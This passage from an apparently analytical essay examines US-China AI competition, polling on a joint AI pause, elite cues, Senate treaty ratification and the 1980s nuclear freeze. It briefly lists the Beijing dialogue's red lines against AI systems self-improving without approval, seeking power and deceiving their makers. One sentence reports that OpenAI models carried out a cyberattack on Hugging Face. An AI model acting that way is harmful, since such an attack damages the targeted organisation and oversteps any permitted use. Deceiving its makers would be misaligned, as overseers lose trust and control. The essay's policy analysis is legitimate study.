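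Several of the same companies had spent years warning about China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that in 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched a Manhattan Project for AI and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official concluded it was a sales pitch. OpenAI's later comments on the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times. This history makes Altman's 2026 statement more informative, because people are more believable when they abandon an argument that has served them well than when they repeat it. Amodei did not abandon the argument. In the same essay that asked for cooperation with China, Amodei also wanted to prevent it from becoming the dominant AI power, and so, like many voters, holds both views.

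Other companies cited the race to fight particular laws. In 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website against SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Meta funded the American Edge Project, which ran advertisements about the race in 2025. Scale AI, which had won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "must win the AI war".

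Companies have used the race argument to support opposite policies. Anthropic wanted tighter controls on chip exports so that China would fall behind, while Nvidia wanted looser ones, arguing that America wins when the world runs on its technology. A researcher who coded only for the word "race" would put both companies in the same category, so the coding scheme needs a separate question about which policy the speaker supports.

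Transformer set out to document one argument, so its examples can't show how often companies used that argument compared with others. A fixed sample, such as every company's comments on the same government plan, would show how common it was. Transformer also discloses that its main funder is a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks.

### Chinese scholars

Xiao Qian is deputy director of Tsinghua University's CISS, which runs the Chinese opinion survey on security. Xiao objects that racing rewards speed over safety and makes China and the United States reluctant to share information. Xiao proposes technical exchanges, an incident channel, joint exercises on system failures, and talks on terminology. Xiao argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. CISS has made a similar case about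 biological misuse, arguing that neither country gains if small groups acquire abilities once confined to state laboratories.

These scholars plainly express the shared-threat view, but they propose communication, and *Beyond the AI Race* does not call for a slowdown. They were also writing in English, partly for foreigners, and their position was close to Xi's. Xiao Junyong (2026) argued for cooperation in *Seizing the window for China-U.S. AI cooperation*, published in Beijing Review, a state magazine. A Chinese scholar who publishes an official view risks little, so such essays are better evidence of what the government tolerates than of what the writers privately believe.

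The government tolerates the rivalry view as well. Asia Times (2026) reports that before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators attributed the American request for talks to fear that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. American talk of a race probably helps people who hold this view. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai complained that the first line of the American AI plan, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who argued for safety guardrails. A study limited to what Chinese scholars write for foreigners would miss this side of the debate.

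### Unofficial dialogues

Unofficial dialogues, also called Track II, bring together experts and former officials who do not represent their governments. Yaqi Li's China Focus essay *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) describes the main ones. The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the most relevant to mutual restraint. They have gathered leading researchers from China and the West five times since October 2023, at Ditchley Park in England and then in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London.

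The Beijing meeting of March 2024 produced the best-known text. Its signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell from Western universities, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang from Tsinghua. They named five "red lines" that no AI system should cross: copying or improving itself without human approval, seeking power, helping to build weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks, and deceiving its makers. They also wanted governments to register the largest models and training runs.

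This demand went further than anything Trump and Xi have agreed to. A ban on self-improvement without human approval could slow development considerably if governments enforced it. But the signatories asked for limits on what AI may do rather than a pause, and they could not enforce those limits themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI models carried out a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face, which is close to what the fourth red line was meant to prevent.

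The people who would have to accept such limits were largely missing. Li writes that the researchers in these dialogues work mostly separately from the specialists who brief Congress on AI strategy, and that those specialists aim to keep America ahead. Private foundations fund much of the dialogue researchers' work. Chinese participants have closer ties to their government, which gives them more influence at home but leaves Western colleagues unsure whether their opinions are independent.

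To show that any of these texts reached official policy, a researcher would need to find distinctive wording from a dialogue in a later government document, and preferably identify a person who carried it from one to the other. The September agreement mentions none of the five red lines. Xi's phrase about human control resembles wording in the Beijing statement, but it is far too common to prove that the statement influenced him.

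The incident channel is a better candidate. Xiao had proposed exploring one, and the Brookings article says its authors had urged the kind of official talks the governments later announced. Still, a hotline between rivals is an obvious idea with a famous Cold War precedent, and Bessent's stated worry was nonstate actors, not the misread accidents that concerned Xiao.

The evidence against the dialogues' influence is more concrete. Brookings and Tsinghua have held twelve rounds of talks since 2019 and produced a glossary of AI terms, last updated in January 2026, so that the two countries could discuss the same things accurately. Li found no mechanism for adding its definitions to American standards. Eight months after that update, the two governments published an agreement that used different names for the technology. Li argues that the dialogues have authority because their participants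 advise governments, but there is more support for Li's other conclusion, that their work rarely reaches policymakers.

Agreed texts also make the parties look more united than they are. For example, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of four days of off-the-record talks in Beijing. Participants could speak frankly because nobody would quote them. But outsiders see only the sentences that both delegations accepted, and not the disagreements, which would be at least as useful for predicting a negotiation.

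### Surveys of elites

No published survey seems to have asked American legislators, American or Chinese officials, or foreign-policy experts whether they would support a joint US-China AI pause, but AI researchers have answered related questions. Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The researchers had high trust in international and scientific organisations to shape AI, but little in national militaries or Chinese technology companies. The American public has similar views. It put international scientific organisations first in the Future of Life Institute's survey, and it largely distrusted the Chinese Communist Party to keep an AI agreement.

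Researchers and the public seem to differ widely on how fast AI should develop. Katja Grace and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. About a third thought slower progress would be better for humanity, and slightly more preferred faster progress. In AP-NORC's poll of September 2026, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slow. Some of that gap must come from the different questions and from events in the three years between the surveys, but it is too wide to dismiss. Researchers may be less worried about the pace because they know more about AI's benefits and because people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to choose to work on it.

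Selection affects every source on elites. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 experts favour a joint pause, and that 30% of supporters but only 10% of opponents accept an invitation to discuss one. The meeting will have 120 supporters and 60 opponents, so two thirds of the participants will favour a policy that most experts reject. If only the supporters sign the final statement, its readers will see no disagreement. Selection is a milder problem in surveys. Only about 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted replied, and people with strong opinions on either side may have been more likely to answer.

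Diplomatic politeness is a separate bias. Officials praise cooperation in front of their counterparts, and legislators may sound tougher on China in front of voters. An anonymous survey reduces this pressure, although officials may still repeat their government's line out of habit. Researchers could also ask respondents what share of their colleagues would support a joint pause, since people can describe a colleague's doubts more freely than their own.

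Elite groups are small, which helps with precision. If a random sample of 100 of the 535 members of Congress answered a survey, the simple margin of error would be 9.8 points. Because 100 is a large share of 535, that margin is multiplied by √((535 − 100)/(535 − 1)), which reduces it to about 8.8 points. In practice, the 100 would not be a random sample, and staff would fill in many of the forms.

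Comparisons with the public also need to account for elites' demographics. Joshua Kertzer, in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), found that many differences in attitudes arise because elite groups contain more older, highly educated men, not because elites have more expertise. For example, if 35% of officials and 55% of the public supported a joint pause, the gap would be 20 points. If support were 43% among members of the public with the officials' mix of age, sex and education, that mix would account for 12 of those points, and expertise or office could explain only the other 8.

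Elites also have different kinds of influence. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who know most about testing AI models often lack authority and the officials who have it can't evaluate the models. A survey should sample the two groups separately. If the testers favoured a verified pause and the officials did not, an average of their answers would describe neither group, and the officials would decide what their government signed.

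## Whether leaders shape public opinion on restraint or are limited by it

Politicians and their voters often agree, and this can happen in two ways. People may adopt the position of a party or leader they already trust, which is called following an elite cue. Leaders may also choose positions their voters will accept, because they fear punishment at the next election or need votes in a legislature to ratify an agreement. A poll on a joint US-China AI pause helps predict which agreements a president would dare to sign if leaders mostly follow the public, but it is little help in predicting opinion after a president takes a side if the public mostly follows leaders.

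### Telling the two apart

Suppose that in March, 45% of Republicans support a joint AI pause. The president endorses it in May, and in June 65% support it. The president may have persuaded a fifth of the party, or may have endorsed the pause after seeing support rise in April. To find out which happened, researchers need to follow the same people over time or control who hears about the endorsement.

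| Evidence | If people follow leaders | If leaders follow people |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews with the same voters before and after a leader takes a position | Voters change their view of the policy | Voters keep their view and think less of the leader |
| An experiment that varies who delivers a message | Answers depend on the messenger | Answers depend on the message |
| An experiment that shows politicians their voters' opinions | Politicians carry on as before | Politicians move towards their voters |

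Leaders can shape public opinion and be limited by it at the same time. Gabriel Lenz's *Follow the Leader?* (2012) used repeated interviews and found that voters often choose a politician first and adopt that politician's policies later. During the 2000 presidential campaign, many people who learned where George W. Bush and Al Gore stood on investing Social Security money in the stock market adopted their own candidate's position. Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope's *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019) made use of the fact that Trump had endorsed both liberal and conservative policies. Republicans who read that he supported a liberal policy became more favourable to it.

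### The same warning from Biden and Trump

Yeung and Xu, in *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States?*, tested whether the source of a warning about China changes how Americans respond to it. In September 2023 they recruited American adults online, with quotas for sex, age and race, and analysed the 3,335 who identified as Democrats or Republicans. A control group read nothing, while everyone else read that the risk of conflict with China was the highest since the end of the Cold War, and that China was building a world-class military, stealing information and subsidising its firms. The text attributed this warning to the Biden administration, the Trump administration or nonpartisan experts.

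Respondents then rated four policies on a five-point scale: more military spending, less scientific exchange with China, less trade with China, and financial support for American companies in strategic industries. Support rose in both parties regardless of who gave the warning. Yeung and Xu estimated 24 effects, one for each combination of messenger, policy and party, and none was negative. If partisans had rejected warnings from the other party, Trump's warning should have lowered support among Democrats, and Biden's among Republicans.

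The warnings' effects on Democrats and Republicans differed significantly in only one of 12 comparisons. Biden's warning raised support for limiting scientific exchange by 0.24 points more among Democrats than among Republicans, which narrowed the gap between the parties. Twelve comparisons would produce at least one such result by chance about 46% of the time, so this difference may not be real. The margins of error for the comparisons were a little over 0.2 points, so the experiment can't rule out modest differences between the parties. The warnings also didn't make Democrats and Republicans dislike each other less.

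Rachel Myrick's 2019 experiment used a similar text but attributed it only to the Trump administration or to nonpartisan experts, and its results were different. The Trump administration version made both parties more assertive towards China, but Republicans much more so, which widened the gap between them. Yeung and Xu think the results differ because both parties had come to regard China as a threat by 2023, so Democrats had less reason to doubt the warning merely because it came from Trump. Their control group did see China as more threatening than Myrick's had, which supports this explanation, but two experiments four years apart differ in many ways.

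If Yeung and Xu are right, a warning about AI might also work from either party, because most voters in both already think AI is dangerous. It is harder to predict whether a president could win support for a joint pause. All of the study's texts pushed people towards more pressure on China, while a president arguing for a pause would be pushing them the other way. The study also never showed respondents one leader contradicting another. Yeung and Xu suggest testing messages from leaders who play down the Chinese threat, particularly Republicans, which is the experiment needed to judge whether a president could build support for a pause.

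In a study of other issues, Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand (2023) gave Americans arguments about a range of policies and told some of them that their party's leader took the opposite side. The arguments persuaded those people about as much as they persuaded the rest. Republicans who heard a good case for a joint pause might therefore move towards it even if they knew that Trump objected.

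### Republicans and Trump's AI policy

A poll of 1,007 likely voters, taken in the two days after Trump's "hoax" posts of 14 September 2026, provides a rough test outside the laboratory. Its one-page results, *Trump and AI* (2026), show that 77% of Republicans approved of his job performance, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy.

The document lists no pollster or sponsor, so nobody should rely on it alone. It is also easy to confuse with the AI Policy Institute's June poll, which also had a sample of 1,007 likely voters, weighted by nearly the same traits. Several other groups describe their methods in similar words, so the resemblance may only reflect a shared supplier.

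Better-documented polls make the unsigned poll's results plausible. Ipsos (2026) also found that 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's overall performance, in a survey of 1,705 adults just after the midterms. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that 57% of Americans thought he had handled AI poorly and 23% thought he had handled it well. The unsigned poll's figures among likely voters were not far off, at 52% and 19%. Neither Ipsos nor UMass confirms the 40% figure.

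If the 40% approval figure is accurate, it is low mostly because many Republicans had no opinion of Trump's AI policy. Forty-two percent were not sure about it, and only 18% disapproved, fewer than the 23% who disapproved of his performance in general. Among Republicans who had an opinion, 69% approved of his AI policy, compared with 64% for the economy in the Ipsos survey.

Leaders can't influence people with a message they haven't heard, and many Americans had probably heard little about Trump's executive order renaming AI "Super Intelligence". Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), from a progressive polling project, found that 59% had heard little or nothing about it. When asked which party they trusted on AI, 44% said neither or were unsure, compared with 20% on immigration.

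But some Republicans knowingly disagreed with Trump. In the unsigned poll, 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation, and 42% thought Trump put innovation first. At least 15% therefore preferred safety while believing that Trump did not. Another 28% thought he put safety first, so some of his approval on AI may have come from people who assumed he agreed with them.

The hoax posts did not turn most Republicans against regulation either. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from early October, 61% of Republican voters and 80% of Democratic voters wanted stricter rules for AI, and a third of Republicans said the Trump administration was not taking the risks seriously enough (reported by the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 in *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待*, 2026).

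His argument about China had not persuaded them earlier in the year. In a March survey of registered voters by Napolitan News Service (2026), 48% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats said lightly regulated AI development was riskier than strict rules that might let China take the lead. If Republicans had simply adopted their leaders' position, they should have been much less likely than Democrats to say this.

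Data centres are the clearest case of voters not following a leader's cue. In late August, Trump wrote that only communities wanting to be "backwards and poor" should refuse them (Zapler, 2026, *More voters sour on Trump's defiant populism*). In the UMass poll, Republicans still opposed a data centre in their own community by 52% to 18%, and even the strongest supporters of Trump's movement opposed one by 42% to 25%. Those supporters were less opposed than other Republicans, so Trump may have had some influence. A leader's word could count for more on whether China would obey an AI agreement, which is harder for people to judge for themselves than a building in their own area.

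### Polls before and after the change of tone

Trump's tone on AI softened between September and November. In an early step, he and technology companies announced voluntary safeguards, which he called "morally binding", according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The table shows Americans' views of his record on AI over these months. Its last column leaves out people who gave no opinion, because some pollsters made it easier than others to avoid answering.

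| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Approve | Disapprove | Approval among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMass Poll | Published 14 September | 23% | 57% | 29% |
| *Trump and AI* | 15–16 September | 19% | 52% | 27% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 31% | 67% | 32% |
| Navigator Research | 1–5 October | 33% | 52% | 39% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, reported by EconoTimes | November | 26% | 56% | 32% |

Approval was higher in the three later polls, which fits the idea that a softer tone helped him. But the rise is small, and each row comes from a different pollster with a different question and sample. A useful comparison would need one pollster to ask the same question in mid-September and late November, and to report Republicans separately.

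Navigator did repeat one question, about whether people viewed AI itself favourably. Among Republicans, 47% were favourable and 48% unfavourable in September, compared with 54% and 39% in early October. Their net favourability moved 16 points in Trump's direction within about a month. This is weak evidence that they were following him, because net favourability in the whole sample also rose by 10 points. If Republicans made up 40% of the sample, everyone else must have moved by about 6 points. Only the remaining 10 points of the Republican shift could reflect a cue that worked specifically on Republicans, and with about 400 Republicans in each survey, that is within the margin of error. Republicans had also been as favourable in December 2025 as they were in October, so alarming news may have worried them in September and then faded.

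Liking AI more doesn't necessarily mean opposing limits on it. No pollster seems to have measured support for a joint pause both before and after Trump changed his tone, so the autumn's events can't be used to tell whether he could have shifted that support.

### Why hawks can make peace more easily

When a leader known for hostility to a rival proposes a deal with it, voters have a reason to believe that the deal is good. The standard example is Richard Nixon, a fierce anti-communist who visited China in 1972. The logic works like a test with few false alarms. Suppose voters think there is a 40% chance that a proposed AI pause is sound. They expect a dove to sign 95% of sound deals and 60% of unsound ones, and a hawk to sign 60% of sound deals and 5% of unsound ones. After the president signs, they should believe that the pause is sound with probability:

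- for a dove, (0.4 × 0.95) / (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.60), or about 51%
- for a hawk, (0.4 × 0.60) / (0.4 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.05), or about 89%

*Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019), by Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks, found that hawks were better placed than doves to start a reconciliation with a foreign rival. In its survey experiments, Americans read about an imaginary president, either a hawk or a dove, who dealt with a rival country. They had more confidence in a hawk's peace offer and were more likely to see the hawk who made it as a moderate. The hawk's advantage remained even when the effort failed.

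Trump would be acting against type if he proposed a joint pause on AI. But voters may suspect him of wanting a deal for other reasons, such as a trade concession or a successful summit. In the example, if they thought he would sign 40% of unsound deals instead of 5%, their confidence that the deal was sound would fall from 89% to 50%, about the same as for a dove. His supporters also haven't always supported his moves towards closer relations with Beijing. In July, most MAGA Republicans still wanted to limit China's power.

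Two polls from May 2026 suggest that Republicans might give Trump some leeway. In the Fox News (2026) poll, 6 in 10 Republicans wanted the United States to regulate AI independently of other countries, while 6 in 10 Democrats preferred coordination. A week earlier, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, polled 750 Republican voters. Rocco reports in *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House’s AI Oversight Proposals* that these voters wanted Trump to negotiate with China on AI. According to the poll's topline report, 77% also supported a plan Trump was considering to have the government test advanced AI before release.

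These questions named Trump and the Fox question apparently did not, so his name may explain why Republicans sounded more cooperative here. Republicans may also see no conflict between holding talks with China and making American rules alone. A pollster could test the effect of Trump's name by describing the same joint pause to all respondents and randomly attributing it to Trump, Democratic leaders or nobody.

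### What ratification costs

Even with public support, a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the US Senate. Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz argue in *The Ratification Premium* (2018) that dovish presidents have to give up more to win that vote. Hawkish senators can hold out for concessions, usually more spending on weapons, and other people treat those senators' support as proof that the treaty is safe.

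The votes on the main nuclear treaties fit their argument.

| Treaty | President who signed it | Senate vote |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Kennedy, Democrat | 80–19 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Nixon, Republican | 88–2 |
| SALT II (1979) | Carter, Democrat | No vote |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987) | Reagan, Republican | 93–5 |
| START I (1991) | George H. W. Bush, Republican | 93–6 |
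| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (1996) | Clinton, Democrat | 48–51 |
| Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (2002) | George W. Bush, Republican | 95–0 |
| New START (2010) | Obama, Democrat | 71–26 |

No Republican president's treaty in the table drew more than six votes against it. Democratic senators tended to favor arms control whoever negotiated it, and Republican senators trusted their own president. Obama had to promise about $85 billion over ten years for nuclear weapons facilities, and 26 senators still voted against his treaty. The president's party can't explain everything, because the treaties differed in content and outside events also mattered. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, for instance, ended any hope of a vote on SALT II.

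A treaty signed by Trump in 2027 would go to a Senate controlled by Democrats, as Reagan's did in 1988, which is the most promising arrangement in the table. If a later Democratic president signed the same treaty and 51 Democratic senators supported it, it would still need 16 Republican votes. Those Republicans might ask for looser rules on military AI or more money for American data centres, and either concession could defeat the purpose of a pause.

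A president can avoid the Senate by making an informal understanding or an executive agreement, but a successor can easily abandon it. Obama never submitted the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a treaty, and Trump withdrew from it in 2018.

### The test-ban vote of 1999

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which would have banned all nuclear test explosions, shows that a large public majority can have little effect. In a June 1999 poll by a Democratic and a Republican firm, 82% of Americans wanted the Senate to approve the treaty. On 13 October, 48 senators voted for it, 51 voted against and one voted "present", leaving it 19 votes short of the 67 it needed.

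The treaty's supporters lost largely because its opponents organised first. Senator Jon Kyl had quietly gathered more than enough votes to block it before Republican leaders offered a vote at less than two weeks' notice. By the time the White House understood that it lacked the votes, 62 senators had signed a letter asking for a delay. A few opponents refused to grant one, and only four Republicans voted for the treaty.

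Opponents of the test ban treaty argued that inspectors might miss small explosions and that America might need tests to keep its own weapons reliable. Six former secretaries of defence opposed it. An AI pause would face very similar objections about cheating and lost strength. The 82% support for a test ban is also higher than any poll has found for limits on frontier AI that include China.

Senators had little to fear from that 82%, because few Americans were likely to base their vote for senator on nuclear testing. Gore promised to resubmit the treaty if he became president, and lost to Bush, who opposed it. Many other issues affected the election, so the result hardly shows that voters had changed their minds about the treaty. But it suggests that people can support a treaty in a poll without voting against politicians who reject it.

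The United States had stopped nuclear testing in 1992, and it still kept to its moratorium for decades after the treaty's defeat. An informal limit can therefore outlast a failed treaty, at least while governments see little to gain by breaking it. That condition may not hold for AI, because companies and governments currently see a great deal to gain from more powerful systems.

### When politicians follow the public

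Experiments on legislators show that public opinion can change their decisions. In 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed more than 10,000 people in New Mexico about a spending proposal before the state legislature. They sent a random half of the members of the lower house the results for their own districts. Members who received the results were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted.

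Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo (2020) tested whether public opinion affects leaders' decisions on national security. They described a military crisis to members of the Israeli parliament and varied what they said about public opinion. Members were more willing to use force when told that the public favoured it, and they expected serious political consequences for defying the public. Jonathan Chu and Stefano Recchia (2022) ran an experiment on British members of parliament about a military presence in the South China Sea. Yeung and Xu cite this experiment as evidence that hawkish publics can make politicians more hawkish, and they worry about a cycle in which leaders alarm the public about China and the public then rewards tougher leaders.

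Politicians don't always look at the evidence, though. When Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter (2021) offered American officials reports on their constituents' opinions, few opened them, and access to the reports did not make officials' beliefs about their constituents more accurate. The letter in Butler and Nickerson's study may have worked because it was short and concerned a vote the legislators were about to cast.

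Trump's own record of following public opinion is mixed. Zapler notes that Trump sided with a minority on AI, tariffs and the war with Iran just before the midterms, but reversed himself on releasing files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. His softer tone on AI could be another partial retreat. The voluntary safeguards acknowledged public worry but set no penalties for companies that ignored them, roughly as one would expect if he wanted to calm voters without doing much. But he was also dealing with Xi, the companies' own warnings and advisers who were already discussing guardrails, so we can't conclude from the timing that he was responding to polls.

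These studies suggest that opinion constrains leaders most when they know what voters want, face a specific decision and expect to lose votes over it. Politicians have plenty of polls showing that voters want AI rules, so those who oppose such rules can't easily claim they didn't know. On a joint pause, they have no good polls by state or district, and no bill or treaty to vote on. The electoral threat is also weak. The Constitution bars Trump from a third term, so other Republicans would bear most of any punishment, and very few voters chose a candidate because of AI in November.

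A small group that cares intensely can also outweigh a large one that doesn't. Suppose 70% of a state's voters support a joint pause and 20% oppose it, but only 1 in 100 supporters and 1 in 20 opponents would base their vote on the issue. A senator who backs the pause risks losing 1% of the electorate, while one who blocks it risks losing 0.7%, so blocking it is safer. If 1 in 50 supporters would base their vote on the issue instead, blocking the pause would risk 1.4%, and backing it would be safer even though no one had changed sides.

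## The nuclear freeze polls of the early 1980s

In the early 1980s, Americans considered a nuclear freeze, a form of mutual restraint much like a joint AI pause. Large majorities supported it, even though most people distrusted the Soviet Union and their president said a freeze would help the Soviets. Researchers can compare polls on the freeze with the votes and treaties that followed.

### From a unilateral halt to a mutual one

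Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, proposed the freeze in the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", which appeared in April 1980. The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores*, which attacked the idea, quotes its central demand for a "mutual freeze on the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons". The freeze would also cover missiles and new aircraft designed to carry them, but both countries would keep the weapons they had. Forsberg's *Bilateral nuclear-weapon freeze* argued that this would preserve the existing parity and prevent either side from gaining a new ability to destroy the other's forces. The freeze had to be complete because that would make it easier for satellites and inspectors to check.

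Peace groups were already campaigning for a unilateral American moratorium. Wittner recounts in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that Forsberg urged them in December 1979 to make it bilateral, predicting that "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you".

The freeze campaign won its first ballots in November 1980, in 59 of the 62 western Massachusetts towns that voted on a freeze. By mid-1982 it was active in three quarters of congressional districts, and that June nearly a million people attended a rally in New York. *Nuclear Freeze* (Lowenthal and Freedman, 1982), a briefing for Congress, attributes part of this growth to the lack of arms talks. The Senate had shelved the SALT II treaty, and the Reagan administration took more than a year to produce a proposal while beginning the largest peacetime military build-up in US history. Some officials had also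 talked about limited and survivable nuclear war.

### Support that depended on Moscow

Forsberg's prediction about public opinion was right as long as the freeze did not favor the Soviet Union. The Christian Science Monitor's *US public yes on freeze, no on Soviet advantage* (1982) reports a New York Times/CBS News poll in which 72% of Americans supported freezing both arsenals at their present levels. Only 30% would support a freeze that gave the Soviet Union an advantage in nuclear strength, so more than half of the freeze's supporters withdrew their support under that condition.

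A May 1983 Gallup poll makes it possible to separate support for mutual restraint from support for unilateral restraint. Gallup interviewed 1,540 adults in person for the National Association of Evangelicals and asked about an agreement for "an immediate, verifiable freeze". Christianity Today's *Evangelicals Are of Two Minds on Nuclear Weapons Issues* (1983) reports that 60% of evangelicals and 75% of non-evangelicals favoured it. Evangelicals made up 17% of the sample, so overall support was about 72%.

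| Poll | Proposal | Support |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/CBS News, 1982 | Freeze on both arsenals at present levels | 72% |
| New York Times/CBS News, 1982 | Freeze that gives the Soviet Union an advantage | 30% |
| Gallup, May 1983 | Immediate, verifiable US-Soviet freeze | about 72% |
| Gallup, May 1983 | Freeze by the United States alone | 22% |

So about half the public wanted a freeze only if the Soviet Union joined. No AI poll has varied China's behaviour as cleanly in its questions, so nobody knows whether as many people today would want an AI freeze only if China joined.

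The fall from 72% to 30% doesn't mean that people were insincere the first time. Forsberg's freeze was supposed to preserve parity, so a freeze that favoured Moscow was a different proposal. Opponents, however, said that the freeze Americans were being offered would favour Moscow. President Reagan claimed in March 1982 that the Soviets had "a definite margin of superiority", so the policy dispute was largely about who was ahead. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *1982 Chicago Council Survey* suggests that Reagan was losing that argument, since more Americans thought the two countries were about equal militarily than thought either was ahead.

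The word "verifiable" also mattered a lot in the Gallup question. About three quarters of the public did not believe the Soviets would agree to on-site inspection of their weapons. Nearly half of Americans must therefore have supported a verifiable freeze while doubting that Moscow would allow one. Similarly, at least 51% seem to have wanted an AI treaty while expecting China to break it. Jim Bell, who analysed the results for the evangelicals, thought people were treating the question as hypothetical. If so, the 72% measured support for a freeze in ideal circumstances.

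Campaigners seem to have understood the problem. In October 1982, the MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue* showed an advertisement that one group aimed at ten Republican members of Congress. The group promised "strict safeguards against cheating" before naming the member who had voted against the freeze.

The Chicago Council's survey is valuable because it also covered elites. In late 1982 it put similar questions to 1,547 adults and to 341 prominent people in government, business, the media and other fields. Over half of the public and four fifths of the leaders wanted the United States to stop building nuclear weapons if the Soviets agreed to stop too. Only minorities wanted it to stop, or to keep building, regardless of what the Soviets did. The public favored an agreement with the Soviet Union even though it gave that country the lowest rating of 24.

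Daniel Yankelovich and John Doble tried to explain this combination in the Foreign Affairs article *Public mood* (1984). They found that Americans had come to believe their country could neither win nor survive a nuclear war. Most still opposed communism, but they no longer saw the Soviets in black and white, and they preferred to avoid confrontation. Yankelovich and Doble concluded that the public was ready for more far-reaching arms control.

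Their account is close to the common-danger hypothesis and describes the public of 1984 well, but it leaves out that people were willing to bargain only under certain conditions. In the Gallup poll, more than half of evangelicals thought American nuclear inferiority was a bigger risk of war than the continuing build-up on both sides. People who believed this could want more missiles because they intensely feared nuclear war.

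### What the president's attacks changed

Reagan attacked the freeze campaign as well as its proposal. In October 1982 he said that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating the campaign's honest supporters, and in November he said that "foreign agents" had helped to instigate it. The FBI found no evidence that the Soviets directed the campaign. But the accusation was easier to make because the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had proposed his own freeze in May and the Soviet press praised the American movement at length.

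Reagan's accusation convinced many people. In a poll reported by TIME after the November elections, 39% agreed that foreign Communists had "duped" the movement's leaders. But support for the freeze hardly changed. Wittner cites five polls from 1983 that averaged 72% in favour and 20% against, virtually the same as six polls from 1982. If the 39% and the 72% describe the same public, at least 11% of Americans supported the freeze even though they thought its leaders had been duped.

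### The ballots of 1982

That autumn, voters in ten states, Washington, D.C., and 37 cities and counties decided whether to endorse a freeze. The ballots covered about a third of the American electorate. According to Wittner, the freeze won in nine of the states and all but three of the other places.

The freeze did less well in the votes than in the polls. The political scientist Austin Ranney tabulated the results in nine of the states and Washington, D.C., and a White House aide's copy is in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Nuclear Freeze (5 of 16)*. Support ranged from 41% in Arizona, the only defeat, to 76% in Wisconsin. Ranney's figures add up to 9.9 million votes for the freeze and 7.0 million against, or 58% in favour.

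In the national polls, support among people with an opinion was about 78% (72/92). Support in the ballots was about 20 points lower, although most of the voting took place in northern and western states, where the movement was strongest. Voters differ from adults in general, and some people who are unsure about a measure vote no. Voters had also heard arguments against the freeze for months. In California, Reagan warned that a freeze would leave the country open to "nuclear blackmail". A TIME article from March 1982, reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons Freeze Movement*, mentions early estimates that the California measure could win 65%. It won 52.5%. A proposal that started at 60% in the polls would have lost after a drop of that size.

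Ranney also noticed that the freeze didn't draw unusually many people to the polls. Turnout on the freeze measures averaged 37.6% of the voting-age population, compared with 40.2% for all the measures he studied. Wisconsin, which voted in a low-turnout September election, and Washington, D.C., where turnout was very low, pulled the freeze average down. Without those two, it was 41%.

Comparing measures on the same ballot is more informative. In California, 7.2 million people voted on the freeze and 7.4 million voted on deposits for bottles and cans. In Massachusetts, where the movement began, more people again voted on bottle deposits. Americans supported the freeze by large margins, but in both states they were no more likely to vote on it than on bottle deposits.

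### Congress and the 1984 election

The main resolution in Congress, from Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield, called for an immediate nuclear freeze. Its opponents could vote instead for a resolution from Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner, which proposed a freeze only after both sides had cut their forces to equal levels. Reagan endorsed this second resolution, which would let his build-up continue in the meantime.

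On 5 August 1982, the House of Representatives voted 204 to 202 to replace the resolution's call for an immediate freeze with reductions followed by a freeze. It then passed the amended resolution 273 to 125. Members who opposed the campaign's proposal could now tell voters that they had supported a freeze.

Democrats gained seats that November, and in May 1983 the House passed a resolution for a mutual, verifiable freeze by 278 to 149. The resolution had little practical effect. The Republican Senate rejected a similar measure, and the House itself voted later in May to release money for the MX, a new long-range missile that a freeze would have stopped. Representatives could satisfy the public majority that favored a freeze by voting for the resolution, and still fund the weapons.

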